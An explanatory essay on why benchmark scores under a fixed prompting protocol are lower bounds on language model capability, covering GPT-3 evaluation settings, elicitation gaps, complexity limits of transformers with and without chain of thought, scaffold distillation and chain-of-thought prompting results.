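# Fixed-protocol benchmark scores as a lower bound on what language models can do

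## What a fixed-protocol score measures and in what sense it is a lower bound

A language model is a program that takes opening text from a user, called the prompt, and continues it by predicting what comes next. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers and a rule for marking them. They usually put the questions to every model in the same way. The protocol is everything they hold constant, such as the wording of the prompt, the available tools, the number of attempts and the marking rule. A fixed-protocol score is the score a model earns under one unchanged protocol. A scaling curve plots these scores against model size or training compute, and such curves provide much of the evidence on how fast language models improve.

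The same model often scores higher with a different prompt. Elicitation is any effort to get a model to show more of what it can do, from rewording the prompt to fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples). If elicitation raises the score of a two-year-old model, the old score understated what that model could do, and some of the rise in benchmark scores since then may come from better elicitation. That share is harder to estimate than it seems, partly because people use "lower bound" for fixed-protocol scores more loosely than the mathematical definition allows.

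### The protocol of the GPT-3 paper

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained eight models of the same design, from 125 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3, each on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They tested all eight without further training in three settings. In the zero-shot setting, the model gets an instruction and no solved examples. The one-shot setting adds one example, and the few-shot setting adds as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens the model can read at once, usually 10 to 100. They drew the few-shot examples at random from the task's training set. On multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options. On open questions, they scored its generated answer by exact match or by overlap with a reference.

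The setting mattered much more on some benchmarks than on others. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. On WebQuestions it scored 14.4%, 25.3% and 41.5% in the same settings. Anyone quoting GPT-3's score on WebQuestions therefore has to choose among three numbers, the highest nearly triple the lowest.

The reference protocol for this whole field was also not completely fixed, and already included a little elicitation. Where a benchmark had a separate development set, the team tried several numbers of examples on it and used the best one on the test set. On three benchmarks, they also adjusted how they compared probabilities because the adjustment had helped on the development set.

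### Presence but not absence

OpenAI gave selected users access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, and some of them soon got better results than the GPT-3 paper had reported. Gwern, an independent writer on AI, wrote, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." The line was on Twitter by 18 July 2020, when a comment in the MetaFilter discussion *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020) quoted it. He argued that the question is whether any prompt works, which a single failing prompt can't settle. He compared this to IQ tests for children, which a child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly ace by accident. One of his examples is Word in Context, a benchmark on the senses of words, where GPT-3 scored below chance in the paper but above 70% with better prompts.

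The protocol also includes the sampling settings, which control how each next token is picked from the model's probabilities. A contributor to the online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most likely next token, GPT-3 can return the same wrong answer every time, even on a question where sampling many answers and ranking them would nearly always find the right one.

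The maxim translates into a short piece of mathematics. Let $S(m,p)$ be the expected score of model $m$ under protocol $p$, and let $P$ be a stated set of allowed protocols. The model's best score over that set is

$$C(m;P)=\max_{p\in P} S(m,p).$$

If $p$ belongs to $P$, then $S(m,p)\le C(m;P)$, because no member of a set exceeds the set's maximum. That is the entire proof, and it uses no facts about language models. The difference $C(m;P)-S(m,p)$ is the elicitation gap, which is zero or positive. Adding protocols to $P$ can raise $C$ or leave it alone but never lower it. (*LLM Capability Limits* (2026) has a geometric version, in which elicitation enlarges the observed "inner hull" of capability.)

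The bound is therefore always relative to $P$, and it depends heavily on what $P$ includes. $P$ might contain only rewordings of one prompt. It might also let the model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers (chain of thought), allow a larger inference budget (more tokens, time or attempts per task), or add a scaffold, a surrounding program that supplies tools, memory and repeated calls to the model. It can even include methods that read the model's probabilities directly instead of asking it for an answer. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) tested six models on English grammar and word choice, both by asking them for a judgement and by reading the probabilities they assigned to the candidate sentences or words. The direct readings generally did as well or better, so a model that answers a grammar question wrongly may still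 assign the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so a fine-tuned model can be treated as either the old $m$ under a wider $P$ or a new $m$. The choice is a convention, and a careful comparison specifies which one it uses. The same applies to post-training in general, the training that developers add after the initial text-prediction phase. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is only a claim about a testing configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) asks AI developers to publish capability results as lower bounds and include those conditions.

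One could also define ability by the average score instead of the maximum. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when the model's average score over a range of questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline. Under that definition, a fixed-protocol score is not a lower bound on ability, because the chosen prompt may score higher than the average prompt. The average better predicts what a casual user will get, but most claims of understated ability concern what someone could get a model to do by working on the prompt for a week, and the maximum is the better measure of that.

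### What has to hold for the bound to hold

The inequality concerns expected scores, but a tester sees only an estimate. With $n$ independent questions and a true score of $s$, the standard error is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, which is 5 percentage points for a score of 50% on 100 questions and about 1.6 points on 1,000. Searching for the best prompt adds an upward bias. If ten prompts all had a true score of 50% and their errors were independent, a tester who tried each on 100 questions and reported the highest score would overstate the true score by nearly 8 points on average. The errors are not independent when all ten prompts are tested on the same questions, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. Brown and colleagues dealt with the problem in the standard way, by choosing on one set of questions and reporting on another.

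For the score to be a lower bound, the marker must also not accept wrong answers, since these could raise the score above what the model can do. Rejecting correct answers only lowers the score, so the bound still holds.

For a score to be a lower bound, the answers also have to come from the ability that the benchmark is supposed to test. Guessing gets 25% on average on a four-option test, and a model that met the test questions during training can do far better than that. Linguists and psychologists use Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence (what a system can do under ideal conditions) and performance (what it does on a given occasion). *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates two ways they can differ with a student who cheats and passes, and one who knows the material but fails from nerves. Gwern's maxim is about the nervous student. Its first half,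 that sampling *can* prove presence, holds only if nobody cheated. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this condition generally holds, because models with high scores on standard reasoning tests often score lower when testers make controlled changes to the problems.

### The quarrel over nonsense questions

A long argument about GPT-3 was about this point, and it began in July 2020 with Kevin Lacker's blog post *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. Lacker used OpenAI's default question-and-answer prompt, which contained five ordinary factual questions with their answers. He asked how many eyes the sun has and how many bonks are in a quoit, and GPT-3 answered one and three. Lacker warned that his prompt contained no nonsense questions, and he linked to a better prompt by Nick Cammarata of OpenAI, which told the model to reply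 "yo be real" to nonsense and gave two examples.

Another blog post, *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, tried an extended version of Cammarata's prompt on 51 questions. GPT-3 caught 14 of the 15 nonsensical ones and accepted 29 of the 36 sensible ones. These results support the maxim less strongly than they appear to. At first GPT-3 dismissed "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense, apparently because both of the prompt's examples that began with "How" were nonsense. The blogger then added two sensible "How" questions to the prompt and included the corrected answer in the 29. The totals also leave out eight sensible questions that the blogger wrote to resemble the prompt's nonsense examples. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including one about why Hawaii has so many rainbows.

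The dispute resumed in 2022, after the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter cited GPT-3's serious answers to absurd questions in *The Economist* as evidence of its hollowness. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a LessWrong post by a user called rictic, responded with a two-sentence version of the "yo be real" instruction. Ernest Davis (2022), of New York University, suspected that this prompt led GPT-3 to separate ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than meaningful questions from nonsense. He added a third permitted answer, "I don't know", along with three examples, and reported every question he tried. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to three meaningful questions, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and "I don't know" to many easy ones. Davis judged that it told the categories apart better than chance but certainly not reliably, though he acknowledged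 that his sample was very small.

Readers on LessWrong also got mixed results. One found that GPT-3 treated a question about Warren Harding's great-grandparents as nonsense. Another ran the prompt with different sampling settings and got names, though probably wrong ones. This reader then drew twenty candidates per question and kept the most likely one, which improved most of the answers, and concluded that poor sampling had hidden the capability. Even with the improved settings, GPT-3 answered "yo be real" to the sensible question of whether ten elephants fit into one Tesla.

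The most interesting objection in that thread is that nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model that gets no warning should start out almost certain that a question makes sense. The objector guessed that the chance of nonsense is 1 in 10,000 before the warning and about 1 in 3 after it. To become 80% confident that a question is nonsense, a model would then need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 40,000 without the warning, but only 8 with it. Crude cues, such as words from two distant subjects in one sentence, might be enough for a ratio of 8.

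If that is right, Hofstadter measured whether a model notices nonsense unprompted, while rictic measured whether it can sort questions after a warning that some are nonsense. Success at the sorting task is a lower bound only on ability at that task. A protocol belongs in $P$ only if it leaves the task unchanged, and a prompt that supplies half the solution changes it. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) makes the related point that one success, particularly one picked for a demonstration, is weak evidence that a model can do a task in general.

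### Two lower bounds do not make a comparison

Suppose model A scores 40 under the standard protocol and could reach 60 under the best protocol in $P$. Model B scores 50 and could reach 55. On the published numbers B leads by 10 points, and at their best A leads by 5. Both published scores are perfectly valid lower bounds. In general,

$$C(B;P)-C(A;P)=\big[S(B,p)-S(A,p)\big]+\big[\text{gap}(B)-\text{gap}(A)\big],$$

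and the second bracket can be positive or negative and as large as the scale permits. To show that B is better than A at their best, one needs a lower bound on B that exceeds an *upper* bound on A. Elicitation never delivers an upper bound. The only free one is the top of the scale, which is useless here: all that B's 50 guarantees is that B trails A by no more than 50 points.

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks from HELM, a leaderboard that uses a fixed baseline prompt, and compared that prompt with several alternatives. When each model used its best-performing prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Smaller open models gained the most and OpenAI's o3 Mini gained little, so the baseline prompt had caused some of the gap between them.

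A scaling curve compares fixed-protocol scores across a series of models. Each score may be a valid lower bound on what that model can do, but the slope between scores is neither an upper nor a lower bound on how much capability changes from one model to the next.

A new protocol can change a curve's level, adding about the same number of points at every scale. It can change the slope, so that large models gain more than small ones or the reverse. It can also change the onset, the scale at which scores first rise above chance. Of these, onset matters most for emergence, the pattern in which a score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises sharply.

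In the GPT-3 paper, few-shot scores averaged over 42 benchmarks rise faster with model size than zero-shot scores do, though Brown and colleagues warn against treating that average as rigorous. The effect is more striking on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage. A fill-in-the-blank format with several examples raised GPT-3's score from 76.2% to 86.4% but lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points, so a team that tested the format only on small models would have rejected it.

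With few data points, these changes are easy to confuse. Scores have a floor and a ceiling, so many curves are S-shaped. Sliding such a curve towards smaller scales raises scores a lot in the middle but little at either end. Someone who tested three models in the middle of the range would report a higher level, while someone who tested three near the bottom would report a steeper slope.

### The two-by-two test

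When a new model under a new protocol beats an old model under an old one, the comparison by itself cannot show which change did the work. Running both models under both protocols can. Write $o$ and $n$ for the old and new model, $p$ and $q$ for the old and new protocol. The total change is $S(n,q)-S(o,p)$, and it splits in two ways:

$$\text{protocol first:}\quad [S(o,q)-S(o,p)]+[S(n,q)-S(o,q)]$$

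$$\text{model first:}\quad [S(n,q)-S(n,p)]+[S(n,p)-S(o,p)]$$

In each line the first bracket is the protocol part and the second is the model part. The two lines agree only if the new protocol helps both models equally. Otherwise they differ by the interaction, $S(n,q)-S(n,p)-S(o,q)+S(o,p)$.

An early experiment contains the four numbers. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) had two GPT-3 models translate French into English. They first reran the zero-shot prompt from the GPT-3 paper, then tried a bare format with "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" after it. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Here, the smaller model represents the old one.

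| Zero-shot prompt | Smaller model (Babbage) | Larger model (Curie) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper's prompt, rerun | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Bare colon prompt | 23.5 | 33.3 |

The score rises by 17.4 points from the top left cell to the bottom right. If the protocol changes first, it accounts for 7.6 points and the model for 9.8. If the model changes first, it accounts for 2.8 points and the protocol for 14.6. The protocol's share of the rise is therefore 44% or 84%, depending on the order. The difference is the 7.0-point interaction, which no arithmetic can assign to either the model or the protocol. Averaging the two orders gives 64%, but this is only a convention, so a report should give the results for both orders.

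Often a cell is missing. The old model may no longer be available, or the new protocol may need a longer prompt than the old model can read. If there are three cells, including either the old model under the new protocol or the new model under the old one, only one order can be computed. A headline comparing this year's model and method with last year's has only the two diagonal cells, so it can't separate the model's contribution from the method's.

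Reynolds and McDonell wanted to show that few-shot testing had understated GPT-3's abilities, but their evidence for this is weaker than its later reputation suggests. On one translation task, a bare prompt with no examples beat their rerun of the GPT-3 paper's 10-shot prompt on the larger model (33.3 against 27.9) but lost on the smaller one (23.5 against 25.1). A second zero-shot prompt, which introduced a "masterful French translator", beat the 10-shot rerun on both models. None of these scores reached the 38.3 that Brown and colleagues had published for 64 examples on the model that Reynolds and McDonell took to be Curie. They could not rerun the 64-shot test, and they had to infer the model sizes because OpenAI had not disclosed them. The published zero-shot scores on this task were clearly too low, and the few-shot scores may also have been.

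### Three readings of a jump

A jump in a score can be a scoring artefact, produced by the marking rule. Exact-match marking, for instance, gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, so steady improvement can stay invisible until every digit is right. Re-marking the same outputs with partial credit can check for this. A jump can also reflect exposed ability, which the model already had but the old protocol failed to show, or added ability, which came from new training or new resources. The Master Key Hypothesis makes a similar distinction between latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, and capabilities that are absent until the model is trained to have them.

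A two-by-two test separates the part of a score change due to the model from the part due to the protocol, but it takes further evidence to tell whether either part is added or exposed ability. For example, the protocol part contains added ability if the new protocol provides a calculator or fifty times as many tokens. If a new model scores higher only because post-training made it better at following the old prompt's format, the model part contains exposed ability.

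Few-shot prompting first raised the question of whether the examples in a prompt teach GPT-3 a task or only indicate which of its existing skills to use. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that left the matter open. Reynolds and McDonell argued for the second answer, and translation suits their case, since ten sentence pairs cannot teach anyone French vocabulary. Their results also fit. With the bare colon prompt, the larger model scored 33.3 with no examples, 27.6 with one and 33.4 with ten. The single example seems to have led the model to treat it as part of a continuing story, and ten examples only brought the score back to where it had been with none. But Brown and colleagues also gave GPT-3 made-up words with definitions and had it use them in sentences. The weights cannot already contain those definitions, so "exposed" does not fully describe what the model does with them.

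## Theory: what a model can compute with and without intermediate steps

Unlike few-shot examples, which change what a model reads before it answers, chain of thought changes how much it computes before answering. Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or circuitry a problem needs, gives a fairly precise account of the difference.

GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers. A transformer sends every token through the same fixed stack of layers, which has 96 layers in GPT-3. In each layer, an operation called attention collects information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. All positions in the prompt go through a layer at the same time, so a longer prompt adds parallel work but no layers. If the first token GPT-3 writes has to be the answer, it computes that answer in 96 layers, however hard the question is. If it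 writes a hundred tokens first, each one goes back in as input, so the answer can depend on a hundred successive passes through the stack.

### Shuffling five objects

Suppose five objects are in a row, ABCDE, and a list of instructions rearranges them. The first four instructions are to swap the first two objects, move the last object to the front, swap the first two again, and reverse the row. Someone who writes down the row after each instruction gets BACDE, EBACD, BEACD and DCAEB. There are only 120 possible rows, so each step is a lookup of the new row from the current row and the next instruction. A longer list needs more of these lookups but doesn't make any of them harder.

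To answer directly, a model needs a different method. It could merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, since two successive rearrangements amount to a single one, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,024 instructions takes ten rounds of merging, and each doubling of the list adds one more. If the list is long enough, a model with a fixed number of layers can't complete all the rounds.

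A cleverer shortcut avoids the extra rounds when there are four objects or fewer. (Web of Lies, a benchmark of chained claims about who is lying, also has a shortcut, which is to check whether the number of accusations is odd or even.) There is probably no such shortcut for five objects. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-object problem is as hard as any in a class called NC¹, and most complexity theorists believe that no fixed number of layers can handle that whole class.

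### What written steps add

The classes in these results form a ladder. "Polynomial" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates can solve, where a gate may have any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ adds gates that check whether most of their inputs are on.
- NC¹ contains what circuits of two-input gates can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as it does in the pairwise merging.
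- L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length.
- NL is the same for a computer that may guess, where a yes counts if some run of guesses leads to it.
- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Each class contains the one before it. Nobody has proved even that TC⁰ and P differ, so most of the limits below rest on conjectures that few experts doubt.

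Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of written steps. They built on their earlier result that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no such transformer can correctly work out the result of every list of five-object shuffles, whatever its weights. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without written steps place them inside TC⁰, so the limit is not specific to Merrill and Sabharwal's model of a transformer.

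Allowing a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length adds little. The model stays within the complexity class L, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete reasoning problem where so few steps would help. Allowing a number of steps proportional to the input length adds more. For any regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, some transformer can then recognise it. The transformer writes the machine's current state as a token, uses attention to fetch the next input symbol, and looks up the next state. The shuffle is a machine with 120 states, so a list of $n$ instructions takes $n+1$ written tokens.

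With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. To show this, Merrill and Sabharwal had a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records what changed in one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. Attention adds up the past moves to find the current place on the tape, then retrieves the last symbol written there. If $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ stands for what transformers can solve with $t(n)$ written steps, and $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ for what a Turing machine can solve in $t(n)$ steps up to a constant factor, then

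$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}\big(t(n)^2+n^2\big),$$

where the tilde ignores logarithmic factors. The right-hand side holds because an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer in about that much time.

The upper limits hold for fairly ordinary transformers, but the constructions need idealised ones. These divide attention equally among some positions, never including the current token, and give the other positions none. The constructions also need a slightly generalised version of the usual normalisation step that lets a layer normalise a chosen part of its input.

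Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied school mathematics in transformers with standard attention, using whole numbers modulo a prime to avoid rounding. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer of fixed depth that answers directly cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations of every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial. If it can write out its working in ordinary notation, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations, and the width need not grow with the problem. The total amount of work is modest, but too much of it has to happen in sequence for the transformer to answer directly. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues (2024) showed that written steps let a finite-precision transformer of constant depth solve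 serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally many layers.

### From theorems to real prompts

The TC⁰ limit guarantees that a direct answer fails at some length but gives no way to find that length, so these results don't prove that GPT-3 needed chain of thought for long problems. Even a list of shuffles that filled all 2,048 tokens of GPT-3's prompt would need only 11 rounds of merging. At four layers per round, that would take 44 of GPT-3's 96 layers. The theorems therefore don't rule out a model of GPT-3's size that answers every such list without intermediate steps.

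These theorems also concern worst cases. A model that gets a single list wrong fails by the theorem's standard, but it might still score 99% on a benchmark.

The constructions are also limited as evidence about actual models, because they show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their upper limits apply to anything a transformer could learn, but their constructions do not imply that training will produce a model that uses the steps. The theory also does not explain why a particular prompt would trigger the right steps, a question that Feng and colleagues leave open.

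Feng and colleagues tested whether small transformers can learn their tasks. For each of four tasks, they built training sets at three levels of difficulty, with a million examples in each set, and trained models on either the full working or the answer alone. Three-layer models trained on the working were nearly perfect, even on systems of five equations whose solutions run to about 500 tokens. Models of three to five layers trained only on answers mostly stayed below 60%. Besides adding depth to the computation, the written steps give a model feedback on every intermediate token during training, while a model trained on answers gets feedback only on the answer. The experiment therefore shows that step-by-step solutions are much easier to learn from examples, but not whether the answer-only models were unable to compute the answers or just failed to learn how.

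### Can a model absorb its scaffold?

A scaffold can supply the extra rounds by calling the model repeatedly. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) asked whether training can move that benefit into the model's weights. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 680,000 parameters, put it inside a scaffold and recorded what the combination did. Then they trained a student model of the same size on the recordings and tested it without the scaffold.

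One task was to write Dyck strings, which are sequences of brackets in which every bracket closes properly. These had 64 brackets of four kinds. The other task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target, on a five-by-five grid. The first scaffold, used on both tasks, estimates after each proposed move how likely the model is to finish correctly from there, and tends to take back moves that lower the estimate. The second, used only on Sokoban, is A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, and considers only the two moves the model ranks highest at each point.

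With A\*, the scaffolded model solved 99% of puzzles from the same distribution as its training puzzles and 98% of a set with mostly longer solutions. Students that started from the original model stayed close to its accuracy, which was well below the scaffold's. Students trained from scratch on the recordings did worse than the original model. More recordings, longer training and other data mixtures made little difference.

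Larger students did better, and on Sokoban with the backtracking scaffold the largest ones outperformed their teacher. With A\*, the gap narrowed from 65 points to 13 as student size increased, but no student closed it. The claim in the paper's introduction that large enough students catch up therefore holds only in some settings. The evidence is also weak that students can absorb a simpler scaffold, which deletes the last four brackets whenever a checker spots a mistake. On familiar Dyck strings, the original model already scored 94.7%, the best student trained on the recordings scored 97.0%, and the scaffold with a perfect checker scored 99.6%. On strings with unfamiliar bracket frequencies, the three scores were 65.0%, 68.0% and 87.3%.

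Gai and colleagues explain the gap with a theorem about finding a route through a network of one-way links. Checking whether a single link exists is a lookup, in AC⁰. A scaffold that makes such lookups and keeps a list of the points it has visited can settle whether a route exists, using at most $N^2$ lookups for $N$ points. Answering directly is as hard as any problem in NL. If TC⁰ does not contain NL, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can do it for every network, even with logarithmically many written steps. So few steps don't help because, with $k$ possible tokens, $c\log_2 n$ steps allow only about $n^{c\log_2 k}$ different transcripts. That number is polynomial, and a circuit of fixed depth can check them all in parallel. (This also tightens Merrill and Sabharwal's limit for that case from L to TC⁰.)

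The theorem doesn't really cover the Sokoban experiment. The A\* students wrote out the whole search before giving a plan, and with enough written steps some transformer can carry out a search. The scaffolds also supplied more than extra rounds. Plain A\* can solve these puzzles without any model, and the model's contribution was to shorten the search record by about 36%. The backtracking scaffold had a verifier to judge its progress, but the student did not. A student may fall short of such a teacher because it lacks depth or the verifier, or because training did not find a good solution.

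A third experiment, on arithmetic modulo 11, better isolates the effect of the written steps. Gai and colleagues trained three-layer models to write only the first $L$ steps of a 20-step calculation and then the answer. Accuracy rose with $L$ and jumped between $L = 18$ and $L = 19$, matching that of the same model in a scaffold whose checker knew the correct next step. Competition mathematics showed the same general pattern. Qwen3-1.7B, a small pretrained model, scored 43.6% with an 85-call scaffold, while a student model of the same size levelled off near 36%.

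### Whose ability is it?

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model is able to do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. By this definition, a model that reliably composes a thousand shuffles when it writes down every row has that ability, even if it fails when it has to answer at once.

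A model "tries" a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at that task. The word does not imply that the model has a will. Harding and Sharadin propose to test for trying by altering the question. If a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57 because it is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the sign. A model that has just read an instruction to output 57 whatever the question also gives the correct answer, but fails the test. Without the condition about trying, the definition would reduce to the maximum $C(m;P)$ with a pass mark. The condition excludes lucky and memorised successes, as well as failures in which the model was doing something else, such as refusing.

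Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function that maps a sequence of tokens to scores for the next token. They treat the prompt, the sampling method and the chain of thought as conditions, like the lighting when an expert inspects a vase for forgery. This comparison is strained for the shuffles, because the loop that feeds tokens back does part of the computing, while better light does none of the expert's judging. If the standard conjecture holds, the function alone cannot compose arbitrarily long lists of shuffles.

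Working with pencil and paper is a closer comparison for chain of thought. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likens chain of thought to a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. Most of us would say that someone who needs paper to multiply two six-digit numbers can still multiply them. We would hesitate if that person also needed an assistant to point out each mistake, as the models in the backtracking scaffolds roughly do. Harding and Sharadin similarly would count a model inside a sufficiently complex scaffold as a new model. They regard the exact boundary as largely a matter of convention, and suggest that whatever testers hold fixed in every evaluation may count as part of the model.

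The shuffle involves both exposed and added ability, as those terms are used for score jumps. The weights already contained the rule for applying one instruction, so writing out the rows exposes it. The new protocol adds the thousand rounds in sequence.

Long before anyone applied the idea to language models, philosophers objected to defining ability as succeeding if one tries. Keith Lehrer argued in 1968 that a person might succeed if they chose to act and still be unable to act, because a phobia prevents them from choosing. A model that never attempts a task under any conditions poses an equivalent problem. Read literally, the definition credits the model with the ability, because it makes no attempt that could fail. Harding and Sharadin partly answer this by arguing that a claim of ability has less support the fewer questions a model attempts. They also concede that their test cannot separate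 two abilities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions.

*CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint* (2025) argues that a model's written steps are a constrained imitation of reasoning patterns from its training text. The paper does not address Harding and Sharadin, but their definition has to rule out rival explanations of this kind. If the explanation is right, a model should tend to fail on problems longer than any it has seen, while a model that applies the rule should still solve them. Feng and colleagues trained a three-layer model on arithmetic with up to 15 operators, and it still performed well on expressions with 16 to 18. This is evidence against pure memorisation, though the test only went up to three operators beyond the training range.

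## The same models under different prompts

Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on single tasks. To test how written steps affect a large general-purpose model, one can keep its weights fixed and change only the prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google did this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2022) with several families of models, most of them in a range of sizes. Each family therefore has two scaling curves on each benchmark, one for each type of prompt. The same weights produced both curves, so any gap between them must come from the protocol.

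### Worked examples

Wei and colleagues started from ordinary few-shot prompts and added the reasoning steps to each example. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The standard prompt gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt first shows that two cans of three make six balls, and that five plus six is eleven. The team wrote eight such examples by hand and used them on four of its five sets of arithmetic word problems.

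The best-known result comes from GSM8K, a set of multi-step, school-level math word problems. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored 17.9% when the examples in its prompt gave only the answers and 56.9% when they also showed the working. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a second model that checked its answers. On problems that take a single operation, the same change of prompt raised scores very little or lowered them.

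It also lowered the scores of most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and clear gains appeared only at around 100 billion. That threshold is imprecise because few of the models are close to it in size. The PaLM series goes from 62 to 540 billion parameters, and the GPT-3 series from about 7 to 175 billion. Only LaMDA, a family of Google dialogue models, has sizes close to the threshold on both sides, at 68 and 137 billion.

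The small models wrote fluent nonsense, and many never reached an answer that the marking program could extract, so they lost some points because of format. Asked how many 6-inch pieces could be cut from a 4-foot wire, the mid-sized PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM converted the wire's length to 48 inches and correctly answered 8.

Two controls test whether the content of the steps matters. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation that solves the problem. In the other, it wrote the worked solution after the answer. In both, the model did about as well as with the direct prompt. There is a theoretical reason to expect the first result. The dots are the same whatever the model has computed so far, so they carry no intermediate result into the next pass. The comparison is slightly uneven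 because the row of dots is shorter than a worked solution, but it makes it unlikely that extra tokens alone produced the gain.

Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting "only provides a lower bound on the capabilities of large language models". An anecdote in their appendix supports this. Two of them tried and failed to write a worked-example prompt that would get a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that let the model do the task perfectly. If the third colleague hadn't tried, the paper might have listed reversal as something the model couldn't do.

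### Five words and forty samples

Worked examples might teach a model the method, so part of the gain could be added ability. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model respond, and then prompted it again for the final answer. Their main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Its score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. When given eight examples that showed answers without reasoning steps, it scored only 33.8% and 15.6%.

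The team tested sixteen phrases on MultiArith, adding one at a time to the prompt. The nine that encouraged reasoning scored between 45.7% and 78.7%, with "Let's think" alone at 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, both close to the score with no added phrase. A tester who tried only the weakest of the nine would have found less than half the gain from the best one.

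Kojima and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. Direct-answer scores again stayed mostly flat as size increased, while step-by-step scores rose steeply among the larger models. In both papers, the curves for instruction-trained GPT-3 models don't isolate the effect of size, because the largest model, text-davinci-002, had newer fine-tuning data than the three smaller ones. But Kojima and colleagues found the same steep rise in the original GPT-3 series, which had no instruction training, and in PaLM.

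One of their largest gains is partly a scoring artefact. In the coin-flip task, several people each flip or don't flip a coin, and the model must say whether the coin is still heads up. The model scored 12.8% with the direct prompt and 91.4% with the step-by-step prompt. But guessing gets about 50% on a yes-or-no question, so a score of 12.8% suggests that the marking program did not recognise the form of many answers. When the team ended both prompts with "The answer is", the scores were 53.8% and 87.8%, which cuts the gain from 79 points to 34. The same check on MultiArith reduced the gain only from 61 points to 57.

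Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, raised the score further by sampling 40 worked solutions per question and taking the most common final answer. Wrong solutions tend to be wrong in different ways, so any one wrong answer is less likely to be the most common. Together, the 2022 studies give six scores for one unchanged model on one benchmark.

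| Protocol for PaLM 540B on GSM8K | Score |
|---|---|
| No examples, direct answer | 12.5% |
| Examples with direct answers | 17.9% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 43.0% |
| Examples with working | 56.9% |
| "Let's think step by step", majority vote | 70.1% |
| Examples with working, majority vote | 74.4% |

The highest score is six times the lowest, which makes the threefold range of GPT-3's WebQuestions scores look modest.

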